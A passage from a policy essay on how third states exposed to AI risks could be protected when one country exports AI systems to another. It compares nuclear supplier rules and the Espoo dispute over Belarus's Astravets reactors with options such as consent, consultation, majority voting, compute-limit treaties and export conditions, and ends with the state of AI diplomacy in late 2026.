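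Supporters could point out that India agreed in return to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, tighten its export controls and refrain from selling enrichment technology to states that lacked it. Inspectors also gained access to more Indian reactors. But India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA describes India's decision to place civilian facilities under inspection as voluntary, and it excludes military ones. Critics argued that importing fuel for power stations would free India's own uranium for weapons. If they were right, the deal increased the danger to Pakistan even though all the imported fuel stayed under inspection.

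India wanted the reactors but could not waive the condition itself. The suppliers could waive it, and they had commercial and diplomatic reasons to do so. Because the group works by consensus, any member could have blocked the exemption, and a few smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, held out for stricter terms before agreeing. Pakistan was not a member and had no vote.

The suppliers kept the treaty's minimum, which required India's imports to go to safeguarded facilities. But they exempted India from their stricter requirement to accept inspection at all its facilities, which had been their main means of persuading countries outside the treaty to give up unsafeguarded programs.

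### The reactors near Vilnius

Belarus, a member of the suppliers' group, bought two reactors from Russia and built them at Astravets, about 40 kilometers from Lithuania's capital. Russia financed the plant with a long-term loan. Here, Russia is state A in the three-state example, Belarus is B and Lithuania is C.

Belarus has no nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards, so the sale of the Astravets plant met the main nuclear condition. But Lithuania feared an accident, and under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, safeguards exist only to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards inspectors therefore have no power to decide whether Astravets was a suitable site for a reactor. The suppliers' guidelines require buyers of enrichment or reprocessing plants to commit to IAEA safety standards, but contain no matching condition for ordinary power reactors.

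Lithuania relied mainly on the Espoo Convention, which has been in force since 1997. It requires a state planning a major project to assess the likely environmental effects across its borders, and to notify and consult the countries that may be affected. The state must consider the assessment and those countries' comments in its final decision, but the countries cannot veto the project.

Lithuania objected in the Council of the European Union's *Intermediary Sessions of the Meetings of the Parties* (2018) that Belarus had chosen the site before completing the cross-border assessment, had not properly justified the choice, and had not given the public in either country a proper say. A severe accident could affect up to a third of Lithuania's population. Lithuania had been asking for a full IAEA review of the site since 2013, but Belarus invited a review mission only in 2017 and, by Lithuania's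 account, excluded population density, earthquake risk and the environmental assessment from it.

The parties to the Espoo Convention largely agreed with Lithuania. At a June 2014 meeting, they found that Belarus had breached the convention when it began building the Astravets nuclear plant, and asked it to cooperate with Lithuania and seek an independent IAEA assessment (Mitev, 2014, *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention*). On February 7, 2019, they decided that Belarus had broken three articles of the convention because its documents did not adequately justify choosing Astravets over other sites.

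The Belarusian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) replied that the convention contains no test of "sufficient" information, that the committee handling the case had never explained what was missing, and that Belarus had not had a chance to comment officially. The first objection has some force, since the convention sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough. But the convention does require a description of reasonable alternatives, including other locations where appropriate, and a reactor site near a foreign capital would be hard to judge without one.

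By then the plant was well advanced. Its first reactor began operating in November 2020. A month later, the parties reaffirmed that Belarus had breached the Espoo Convention and told it to apply the convention properly in future (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Parties to the Espoo Convention reaffirmed that Belarus had failed to comply*). The second reactor followed in May 2023. That December, the parties unanimously confirmed the violations again and noted insufficient progress, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of the Environment (*Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations*, 2023).

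The pressure led Belarus to carry out the safety tests that the EU had designed for reactors and to let European regulators review the results, though Belarus did not present its own report until 2017. The regulators recommended improvements to the plant. The 2019 finding also gave Lithuania a legal argument for refusing to buy the electricity, according to The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity* (2019). However, the reactors stayed at the same site, and Lithuania gained no say in whether they should run.

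Belarus now wants a third reactor. In September 2026 Lithuania's nuclear regulator warned that Belarus had still not assessed how the plant might affect the Vilnius region, and said it was receiving no information about safety improvements. Lithuania's foreign minister raised the expansion with the head of the IAEA on October 13, according to Kauno diena's *Su TATENA vadovu susitikęs Kęstutis Budrys* (2026). Lithuania then held an exercise 30 kilometers from the plant to practice responding to radioactive contamination, according to Pozirk's *Lithuania holding nuclear safety drill near Belarusian border* (2026). Two weeks after the IAEA meeting, the Belarusian energy minister said that a framework agreement with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, was nearly ready, the Russian state outlet Вести.ru reported.

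*Hazardous installations outside the EU* (2026), an academic study of the case, concludes that the proceedings showed the practical limits of environmental assessment. Lithuania proved repeatedly that Belarus had not followed the procedure. But the convention sets no minimum distance from a foreign city and no maximum risk, so Belarus could have built a reactor at Astravets even after a perfect assessment.

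### What made the limits workable

| Hazard and treaty | Who must agree | Unwaivable limit | Who verifies | What third states can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed chemicals (Rotterdam) | Importing state | None on a chemical's use | Importing and exporting governments | Refuse their own imports |
| DDT (Stockholm) | The parties jointly set the permitted uses | Disease control only | Governments report, and scientists monitor the environment | Propose and vote on listings, demand conciliation |
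| Mercury (Minamata) | Importing state, in writing | Permitted source and permitted use | Mainly the exporting and importing governments | Press for a shorter list of permitted uses |
| Nuclear material and equipment (Non-Proliferation Treaty, suppliers' guidelines) | Exporting and importing states | IAEA safeguards | IAEA inspectors | Block exemptions if they belong to the suppliers' group |
| Reactor near a border (Espoo) | State that builds it | Assessment and consultation, but no limit on the risk | A committee that examines documents | Comment, file a complaint, refuse the electricity |

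The stronger limits had practical advantages. Officials could measure the substance, few suppliers had to comply, and in the nuclear case inspectors could enter the buyer's plants. AI also has few leading suppliers, at least for now, but inspection is feasible mainly when the provider hosts the model, and measurement is the hardest problem.

A laboratory can identify DDT or mercury in a sample. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and if a plant's stock is short, they know that material is missing. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who found B's weights on the right machine would not know whether D had a second copy. AI also has no counterpart to the 20 percent line for enrichment. Safety tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. The chips that run large models are physical goods and easier to count,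 but counting them reveals little about what the models can do.

The permitted-use rules for DDT and mercury would be hard to apply to AI model weights for a similar reason. DDT for malaria control goes to health agencies in known quantities, and a farmer who diverts some has to carry it away. But the same copy of a model can help a hospital repair its software and later help a criminal attack another hospital.

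Hosted access would let the provider block the second request. It also satisfies much of the suppliers' guidelines for enrichment plants, because B can use the technology without being able to copy it. It is better in one respect, because the provider can switch the model off from abroad. But the provider profits from the sale, while IAEA inspectors work for an agency that sells no reactors. No treaty gives international inspectors a comparable right to examine AI models or the records of their use.

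Having few suppliers makes export conditions effective only while others can't catch up. Enriching uranium has remained difficult and expensive for most countries for eighty years, so exporters' conditions mattered for decades. But published AI models trail the leading ones so closely that if an exporter attached strict conditions to a new model, the importer might need to wait only months for a free one with similar abilities and no conditions.

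## Whose agreement, or which rules, could protect third states from AI risks?

Importer consent leaves people in C exposed, but B would still have good reason to insist on it, because much of the harm an AI system can do falls on the country that uses it. B's government is the right one to ask for consent to that risk.

### What importer consent can still do

Suppose a company in A offers B's welfare ministry a system that decides who receives a pension. If the system wrongly cuts off 50,000 people, nearly all of them will live in B. Officials there know the pension rules and can check whether the system correctly interprets what people write to it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a summit in Barbados in November 2026 that AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).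 B therefore can't infer much from a good score on a safety test in English. It could refuse to buy the system until it had passed a test in B's own languages.

B could also set conditions that limit its dependence on the supplier. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at the summit that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale". The opposite danger is losing access that users want to keep, as happened to foreign users under the June 2026 order. B could ask the company for a long notice period or a working substitute, but no contract with the company would stop A's government from ordering an immediate suspension.

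A right to refuse is less useful against surveillance. B can use it to turn away a camera network that would send records of its citizens' movements to servers in A. But the right doesn't protect dissidents if B's own police want the network to follow them, because the government that is supposed to protect them is the one buying it.

Some of B's conditions would help C too. If an agent working for a hospital in B began attacking computers in C, B's government could stop it if it had Mottley's switch. But officials in B would have to notice the attack and want to end it. The switch would also have to work on every copy of the model, which is much easier if the company hosts it. C therefore needs some protection that does not depend on B.

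### Asking every exposed state

One way to protect C would be to give every state that the system might endanger the same right to refuse that B has. A would notify all of them, and the transfer could go ahead only if they all agreed.

Suppose the system exposes 100 states to risk and each has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6 percent. For an even chance of unanimous agreement, each government would have to be about 99.3 percent likely to agree. If the system exposed 190 states, the chance that all agreed, at 95 percent each, would be about 1 in 17,000. Shared evidence changes the result, as it did for the company that needed only one acceptance. If every government relied on the same trusted safety report, the chance that all 100 agreed could rise towards 95 percent.

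Giving every state a veto would also invite abuse. In *Against Consent*, the American law professor Guzman (2012) attacks the role of state consent in international law and warns that consent requirements create many points at which one state can hold out. A government might refuse B's import because of an unrelated border dispute, or demand money for its signature. Unanimity also allows only changes that leave nobody worse off, so it blocks many in which the winners would gain more than the losers lose.

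Defenders of unanimity can reply that if B gains more than everyone else loses, it can in principle compensate them all and still gain. Guzman accepts this in theory but points out that bargaining gets harder as the number of parties grows. The world trade system began with 23 states and had 153 when he wrote, and its latest round of negotiations had by then lasted more than a decade with no agreement in sight.

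One can also reasonably argue that refusal is the right default when a mistake could kill everyone, but this supports a veto only over a few extremely dangerous systems, not over every translation program. Someone would have to decide which systems to list. Letting C add any system it feared would give it a general veto, but A might not list any if the decision were left to it.

A universal veto would be hard to create in any case, because A and B would have to accept it. Guzman gives the example of a state whose factories pollute its neighbor. The polluter can refuse stricter rules even though they would help the neighbor more than they would hurt the polluter. The right to refuse new obligations would protect A and B in the same way. Guzman also notes that a consent requirement can't protect a state from an agreement it hasn't joined. Oil-exporting countries agreed among themselves to form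 the OPEC cartel, without asking the countries that pay the higher prices.

### Notice and consultation without a veto

A and B might more readily accept a duty to consult. Before a transfer, the exporter could send a central office a notice describing the system's tested abilities, its safeguards and who would run it. The office would pass the notice to every government, and B would have to wait a fixed time for comments and answer them in writing before deciding. A central office would spare B the nearly 200 separate consultations that the International Law Commission's prevention articles might otherwise require.

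The idea has some political support. On September 21, 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, issued an appeal that Finland's president published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Such a meeting could happen before anyone had proposed a sale, so C could raise its objections while the company was still deciding what to build. The appeal does not specify where the thresholds should lie or what a meeting could decide.

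One objection to requiring consultation is that B can consult and then go ahead anyway. Belarus consulted Lithuania poorly about the reactors at Astravets and still built them.

Even so, advance notice of AI risks is more useful to C than notice of the reactor was to Lithuania, which can't move its capital away. If C learns that a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software, it can have the hospitals repair that software before the model arrives in B. A few months' warning could prevent much of the harm even if B ignored every comment. This benefit is greatest for cyberattacks and much smaller for an engineered pandemic, for which C might need years to prepare.

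Notice also creates a danger, because if A tells 190 governments which weaknesses a model can exploit, some officials may use the information or leak it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a partial answer to the UN Security Council on September 23. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) that he called for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share emerging vulnerabilities and threats. C's hospitals would then get the details they needed without A publishing them. A would probably share less with a state it considered hostile, even though that state's patients would be in just as much danger.

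The six-month waiting period in the prevention articles is long, given that published models trail the leading ones by less than a year. B could fairly complain that its purchase had lost half its value by the time it finished consulting. A shorter period would suit B better but would help only governments that had experts ready to read the notice. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could partly make up for a lack of such experts. Guterres described its purpose in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) as giving all countries the same evidence to work from.

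### Letting a majority decide

If consultation is too weak and a universal veto too strong, governments could vote instead. Suppose again that 100 governments judge a system, each with a 5 percent chance of misjudging whether it is good for the world.

| Rule | A harmful system goes ahead | A beneficial system goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government may accept it | 99.4% | Almost always |
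| All 100 governments must agree | Almost never | 0.6% |
| At least 51 governments must agree | Almost never | Almost always |

A majority vote does so well here because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. It would do much worse if the governments had all read the same flawed test report. The calculation also assumes that each government votes for what it thinks is good for the world. If 60 countries expected to gain a little from a system that seriously endangered the other 40, the system could pass. B might also buy votes with aid.

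Guzman makes the general case for binding some states without their agreement, and considers three reasons for requiring consent. The first is that it may make states more likely to comply, but he replies that a rule can be worth having even if states sometimes break it. The ban on war crimes, for example, does good if it prevents some of them. The second is that consent may make rules legitimate, but he points out that most people would call it undemocratic for a country's parliament to need unanimity to pass a law. The third is that consent protects states from rules that harm them. He accepts this, but argues that consent also blocks a great many good rules. The European Union faced the same problem as it grew, and in 2009 it expanded qualified majority voting, in which a large majority can bind the rest.

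The comparison with a parliament is weaker than it looks, because a citizen who loses a vote belongs to the same political community as the winners, can try to reverse the decision at the next election and usually has courts to protect her basic rights. People in C would have few of these protections against a world majority. Guzman himself proposes much less than a world parliament. He recommends that states give more weight to "soft law", meaning norms that do not formally bind them, when international organizations and tribunals produce it. For example, an expert body might publish a standard for exporting powerful models, and other governments would expect A to follow it or explain why not. A government that cared about its reputation would be embarrassed to ignore the standard, but it could still do so if it wanted the sale badly enough.

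Moving away from consent may also fail to produce majority rule. *The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014) examined competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism to see whether international law was becoming less dependent on consent. It found that the law remained largely consensual, but that governments increasingly bypassed it through informal arrangements and unilateral action, often with a clear hierarchy among states. In Krisch's view, most countries lose control under these arrangements and only the most powerful keep it. The June 2026 order fits this pattern, since one government decided, without a treaty or a vote, who in the world could use two AI models.

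Krisch's findings point to a serious risk for C, which might give up its veto in the hope of a fair vote and end up following rules made by the United States or China. Guzman lists the UN Security Council among the few bodies that can bind states without their specific consent. The Council would not solve this problem, because the United States and China are both home to leading AI developers and each can veto its decisions.

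Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, doubt that weak states have much to lose from the decline of consent. They argue that consent never restrained powerful states much, because those states could get it from countries that had no real alternative. They quote the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compared the consent of most states to clicking "I Agree" on a software company's terms. Benvenisti and Downs suspect that exposing how little consent means may protect weak states better than the appearance of consent did. When powerful states can no longer use formal agreement to justify what they do, critics can press them to give reasons and to hear people whose interests they had disregarded.

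This argument supports rights to be heard, and so consultation, more than majority voting. The comment is short and offers a suspicion without testing it systematically. Astravets counts against it, since Belarus gave reasons for years without changing the site. But Benvenisti and Downs are persuasive that C would not be giving up much. A formal right to refuse is worth little to a country whose hospitals run on A's models, because A can threaten to withdraw them.

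### Conditions that no importer can waive

Governments could agree beforehand on conditions that every transfer must meet, instead of voting on each one. The chemical and nuclear treaties work this way. For AI, the conditions might cover security for model weights, independent testing before supply, and monitoring of running agents. B could not waive any of these conditions, though it could still refuse a system that met them all.

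Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. States would create an International AI Organization to agree on minimum standards and certify countries that enforced them. It would certify each country's regulatory system and leave national regulators to oversee companies, which would give international inspectors fewer chances to steal trade secrets. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling those countries specialized chips and other inputs.

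Those trade bans would give B a selfish reason to refuse the system. In the earlier example, B accepted a system worth $20 billion because nearly all the expected loss fell on others. If breaking the common standards would cost B $30 billion in lost trade, B would refuse the system even if it cared nothing about people in C. Trager and colleagues add that the organization could make enforcing the bans a condition of certification. A country that quietly kept trading with B would then risk losing its own markets.

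The plan would work only if enough large markets joined, because a ban by five small countries would barely affect B. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller group and expanding it. They also limit the plan to civilian AI, because they expect military agreements to take longer. The plan would therefore not cover a system that B bought for its armed forces, though that might alarm B's rivals most. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments would settle the structure within six months of a global summit. Three years later, the September 2026 appeal was still for UN members to "explore" an international institution.

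Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set safeguards and check national regulation. A supporting agreement would enforce this by barring countries without certified regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An agreement among a few governments could therefore cover most of the chip supply.

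Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less effective if better methods reduced the computing power needed for leading models, or if developers could spread their training across many sites. The plan also does more to control who trains a model than who uses one. Trager and colleagues point out that running a finished system takes much less computing power than building it. If B receives weights that it can run on chips it already owns, a ban on new chips won't protect C, so the conditions would have to cover the weights too.

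Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Security Council in September that countries could start with agreements all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and build systems for evaluating and verifying what frontier models can do. Hardly any government would publicly claim a right to import AI that helps develop such weapons, so the ban itself should be easy to agree on. Verification would be harder, because a model that helps vaccine researchers may contain much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

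Liability would give the company another reason to take care after delivery. A treaty could let people in C sue the company in A's courts, or require it to carry insurance for damage abroad, as some treaties already require of nuclear plant operators. At the Barbados summit, Mottley agreed that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. An insurer that expected to pay for such attacks would charge careless companies more. Liability would work best for losses of millions or billions of dollars. No insurer could cover a catastrophe that killed much of the world's population, so protection against one would depend mainly on the rules on testing and supply.

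### A treaty against building the most dangerous systems

Some researchers think the conditions should apply before a dangerous system exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that would halt progress towards AI systems far beyond human ability until researchers knew how to build them safely. They expect this could take decades. If the treaty worked, A's company would have no such system to sell, and B's consent would not matter.

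The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be free of controls. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the proposed limit. To enforce the limit, governments would locate existing chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the equipment in a monitored facility, at first with inspectors on site. The treaty would also restrict research that could make AI more powerful without more computing power.

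The treaty would protect C from future systems better than any import rule, because it would also cover a company that was only testing a system at home. But it would leave existing AI in use, so C would still need conditions on supply. If governments had signed the treaty in late 2026, for example, it would have stopped the next generation of systems without settling how A could sell the current one to B.

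Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would have major drawbacks: people would lose benefits from better AI, inspections might reveal secrets, and the controls could give authoritarian governments new opportunities. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the treaty, but they accept that experts disagree about the risk and that governments do not yet have the will to sign. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in a million could consistently reject the treaty and still want strict conditions on exports.

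The treaty also gives most states little say over how it runs. The United States and China would form its first Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues say that a small council can change the rules quickly and reflects the actual distribution of power. They are probably right that no such treaty could work against either country. But C would depend on two governments with large AI industries, and might reasonably worry that they would raise the ceiling once it suited them.

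### Who decides when the limits end?

A limit protects C only as long as it lasts. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined how comparable agreements end, including nuclear arms treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of them gives criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most of their provisions on ending apply when one state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

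Finke recommends that an AI agreement start with a fixed period in which the limits stay in place. A new organization, set up at the start, would use this time to work out the conditions under which development could safely continue. Governments would later raise the ceiling on computing power in stages as those conditions were met. A state could leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its interests.

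The four-month notice period is based on how fast a data center can be built. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months. Finke reasons that if a state outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to train a leading model, members would need to be free of the agreement's restrictions within that time to keep their lead. The notice period is short, at about the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study, and would give C only a few months to prepare for the return of unrestricted development.

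A right to withdraw lets B get around conditions it can't waive as a member, because it can leave the agreement and then accept a forbidden system. Finke replies that without an exit, governments unsure of their future interests might refuse to join, or might break the rules secretly if they felt trapped. Withdrawal can also end in dispute. The United Nations, for example, does not recognize North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. The drafters could reduce C's exposure by keeping the limits in force after withdrawal for systems that a country acquired while it was a member.

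It also matters who sits on the new organization. In Finke's example, the NATO countries and China sign, and other states may stay outside, at least at first. If only the signatories chose the people who set the conditions for relaxing the limits, C would be in the same position as before. Finke considers asking a council of experts to judge the danger, but warns that governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter most. For example, if C's government feared cyberattacks on its hospitals, it might want to keep the limits even after experts in A had concluded that extinction was unlikely.

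### Would the limits keep poor countries poor?

Many governments have a more immediate reason to distrust such limits. Rich countries and China built the leading models with few international constraints. If they now set strict conditions on everyone else, they could keep using a technology that may bring better medicine and faster growth, while telling poorer countries that the same technology is too dangerous for them.

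The proposals make this a serious objection. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, including many trained with more computing power than it would allow for new ones. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, or 20 times the ceiling. American companies could keep running models of that size, while a developer in Nigeria could not train one. Governments that resisted might face sanctions and visa bans. Belfield's chip agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation, and a country may lack regulators because it is poor. The trade bans that Trager and colleagues propose on goods with uncertified AI in their supply chains could also become much harsher as AI spread, covering most of a country's exports once most factories used it.

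The TRIPs agreement is a precedent for pressure of this kind. Developing countries opposed stronger international protection of patents and copyrights because they benefited from easy access to other people's inventions, but they accepted TRIPs in the 1990s because they could not join the World Trade Organization without it. According to Guzman, they may have accepted stricter patents in exchange for better access to markets, or they may have had only a choice between giving in and losing their place in the trading system, in which case there is no reason to think the agreement made them better off. An AI agreement that countries joined only to get chips would raise the same doubt about whether they had really agreed.

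The main reply is that poor countries are also exposed third states. In the earlier example of 800 countries that each import a system, every country imports once and is exposed to the other 799 imports. A country that defends its right to import without conditions is also defending that right for every other country, even when their imports endanger it. The same attack may endanger poor countries more than rich ones, because their hospitals and banks have fewer people to repair the damage. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Mottley said at the Barbados summit that safety and inclusion are inseparable and that a country unable to understand and regulate AI can't protect its people.

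Some governments outside the rich countries have publicly accepted that reasoning. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the September appeal for more control, and Sierra Leone signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris in November. These signatures don't prove that most poor countries agree, since governments that disagreed could decline to sign. The same leaders also want access to AI. The September appeal calls for stronger oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Mottley wanted all countries to be able to develop and test AI for themselves and decide how to use it, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

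The reply therefore justifies limits, but not every way of dividing the burden they impose. If a system is too dangerous for B to run because of what it could do to C, it is usually also too dangerous for A to run. People in C have no reason to care whether the agent attacking their bank belongs to a ministry in B or a company in A. Rules that forbid the export but allow the same use at home protect A's lead as well as C's safety. A could sometimes justify stricter rules for B by showing that its own security was much better, but it would then have to let B qualify by reaching the same standard.

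Money and access could remove more of the unfairness. Trager and colleagues would let countries use the international organization's staff to monitor companies, so that a small state would not need a large regulator. Belfield's agency would also have the job of spreading research and benefits. Participants in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of computing power, and Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries build their own abilities. Hosted access could also meet many needs, since a hospital in B mostly wants a reliable diagnosis and has little use for the weights.

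None of this fully satisfies a country that wants to build its own leading models to be independent. Hosted access leaves it dependent on a foreign supplier, as European officials complained in June 2026. The world could accept either a few developers or many under the same strict rules, though many would mean more places to inspect. Allowing many is fairer, but each additional copy of the most powerful models would give thieves another target. Poor countries have good reason to demand a vote on that choice, because they would bear the burdens of either option.

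### Where governments stood in late 2026

Diplomats were moving faster by the autumn of 2026 but had not settled on any of these arrangements. On September 16 Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated and unverifiable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the United States, by contrast, President Donald Trump brought together leading executives that month, and they signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

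The Paris Call followed on November 9. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the call's full text and lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. They include France, Britain, Canada and Japan, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China is on the list. Two weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

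The Call includes several provisions that C would want. Signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to share timely information about serious incidents. Policy makers recognize that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, which would help C if a company hosted B's model, but not if B had received the weights.

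However, the Call sets no common limit on risk and no deadline. It also leaves open whether the signatories will create a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth. Macron has suggested strengthening it by letting companies into a market only if they accept its principles. This resembles the trade conditions of Trager and colleagues, but would put pressure on companies instead of countries. If the European Union adopted it, a company in A would have to consider C's safety even when selling to B, provided the principles had become precise enough to enforce.

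Guterres made the broadest appeal at the Barbados summit on November 23, asking governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, common approaches to testing and help for countries that could not otherwise apply it. He also said countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). That principle would cover C as well as B, because it applies to any exposed country, whether or not that country takes delivery.

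The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, lets every country discuss how to govern AI. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first meeting had never before joined any discussion of the subject. But taking part does not give C a say in A's sale to B, and neither the September appeal nor the Paris Call gives C a right to advance notice of that sale or a vote on it. If C objected today, its strongest legal basis would still be the general duties to prevent harm and to consult that the International Court of Justice has recognized.

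Guterres's deadline for a framework is November 2027. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade the governments that host the leading developers to accept the framework.
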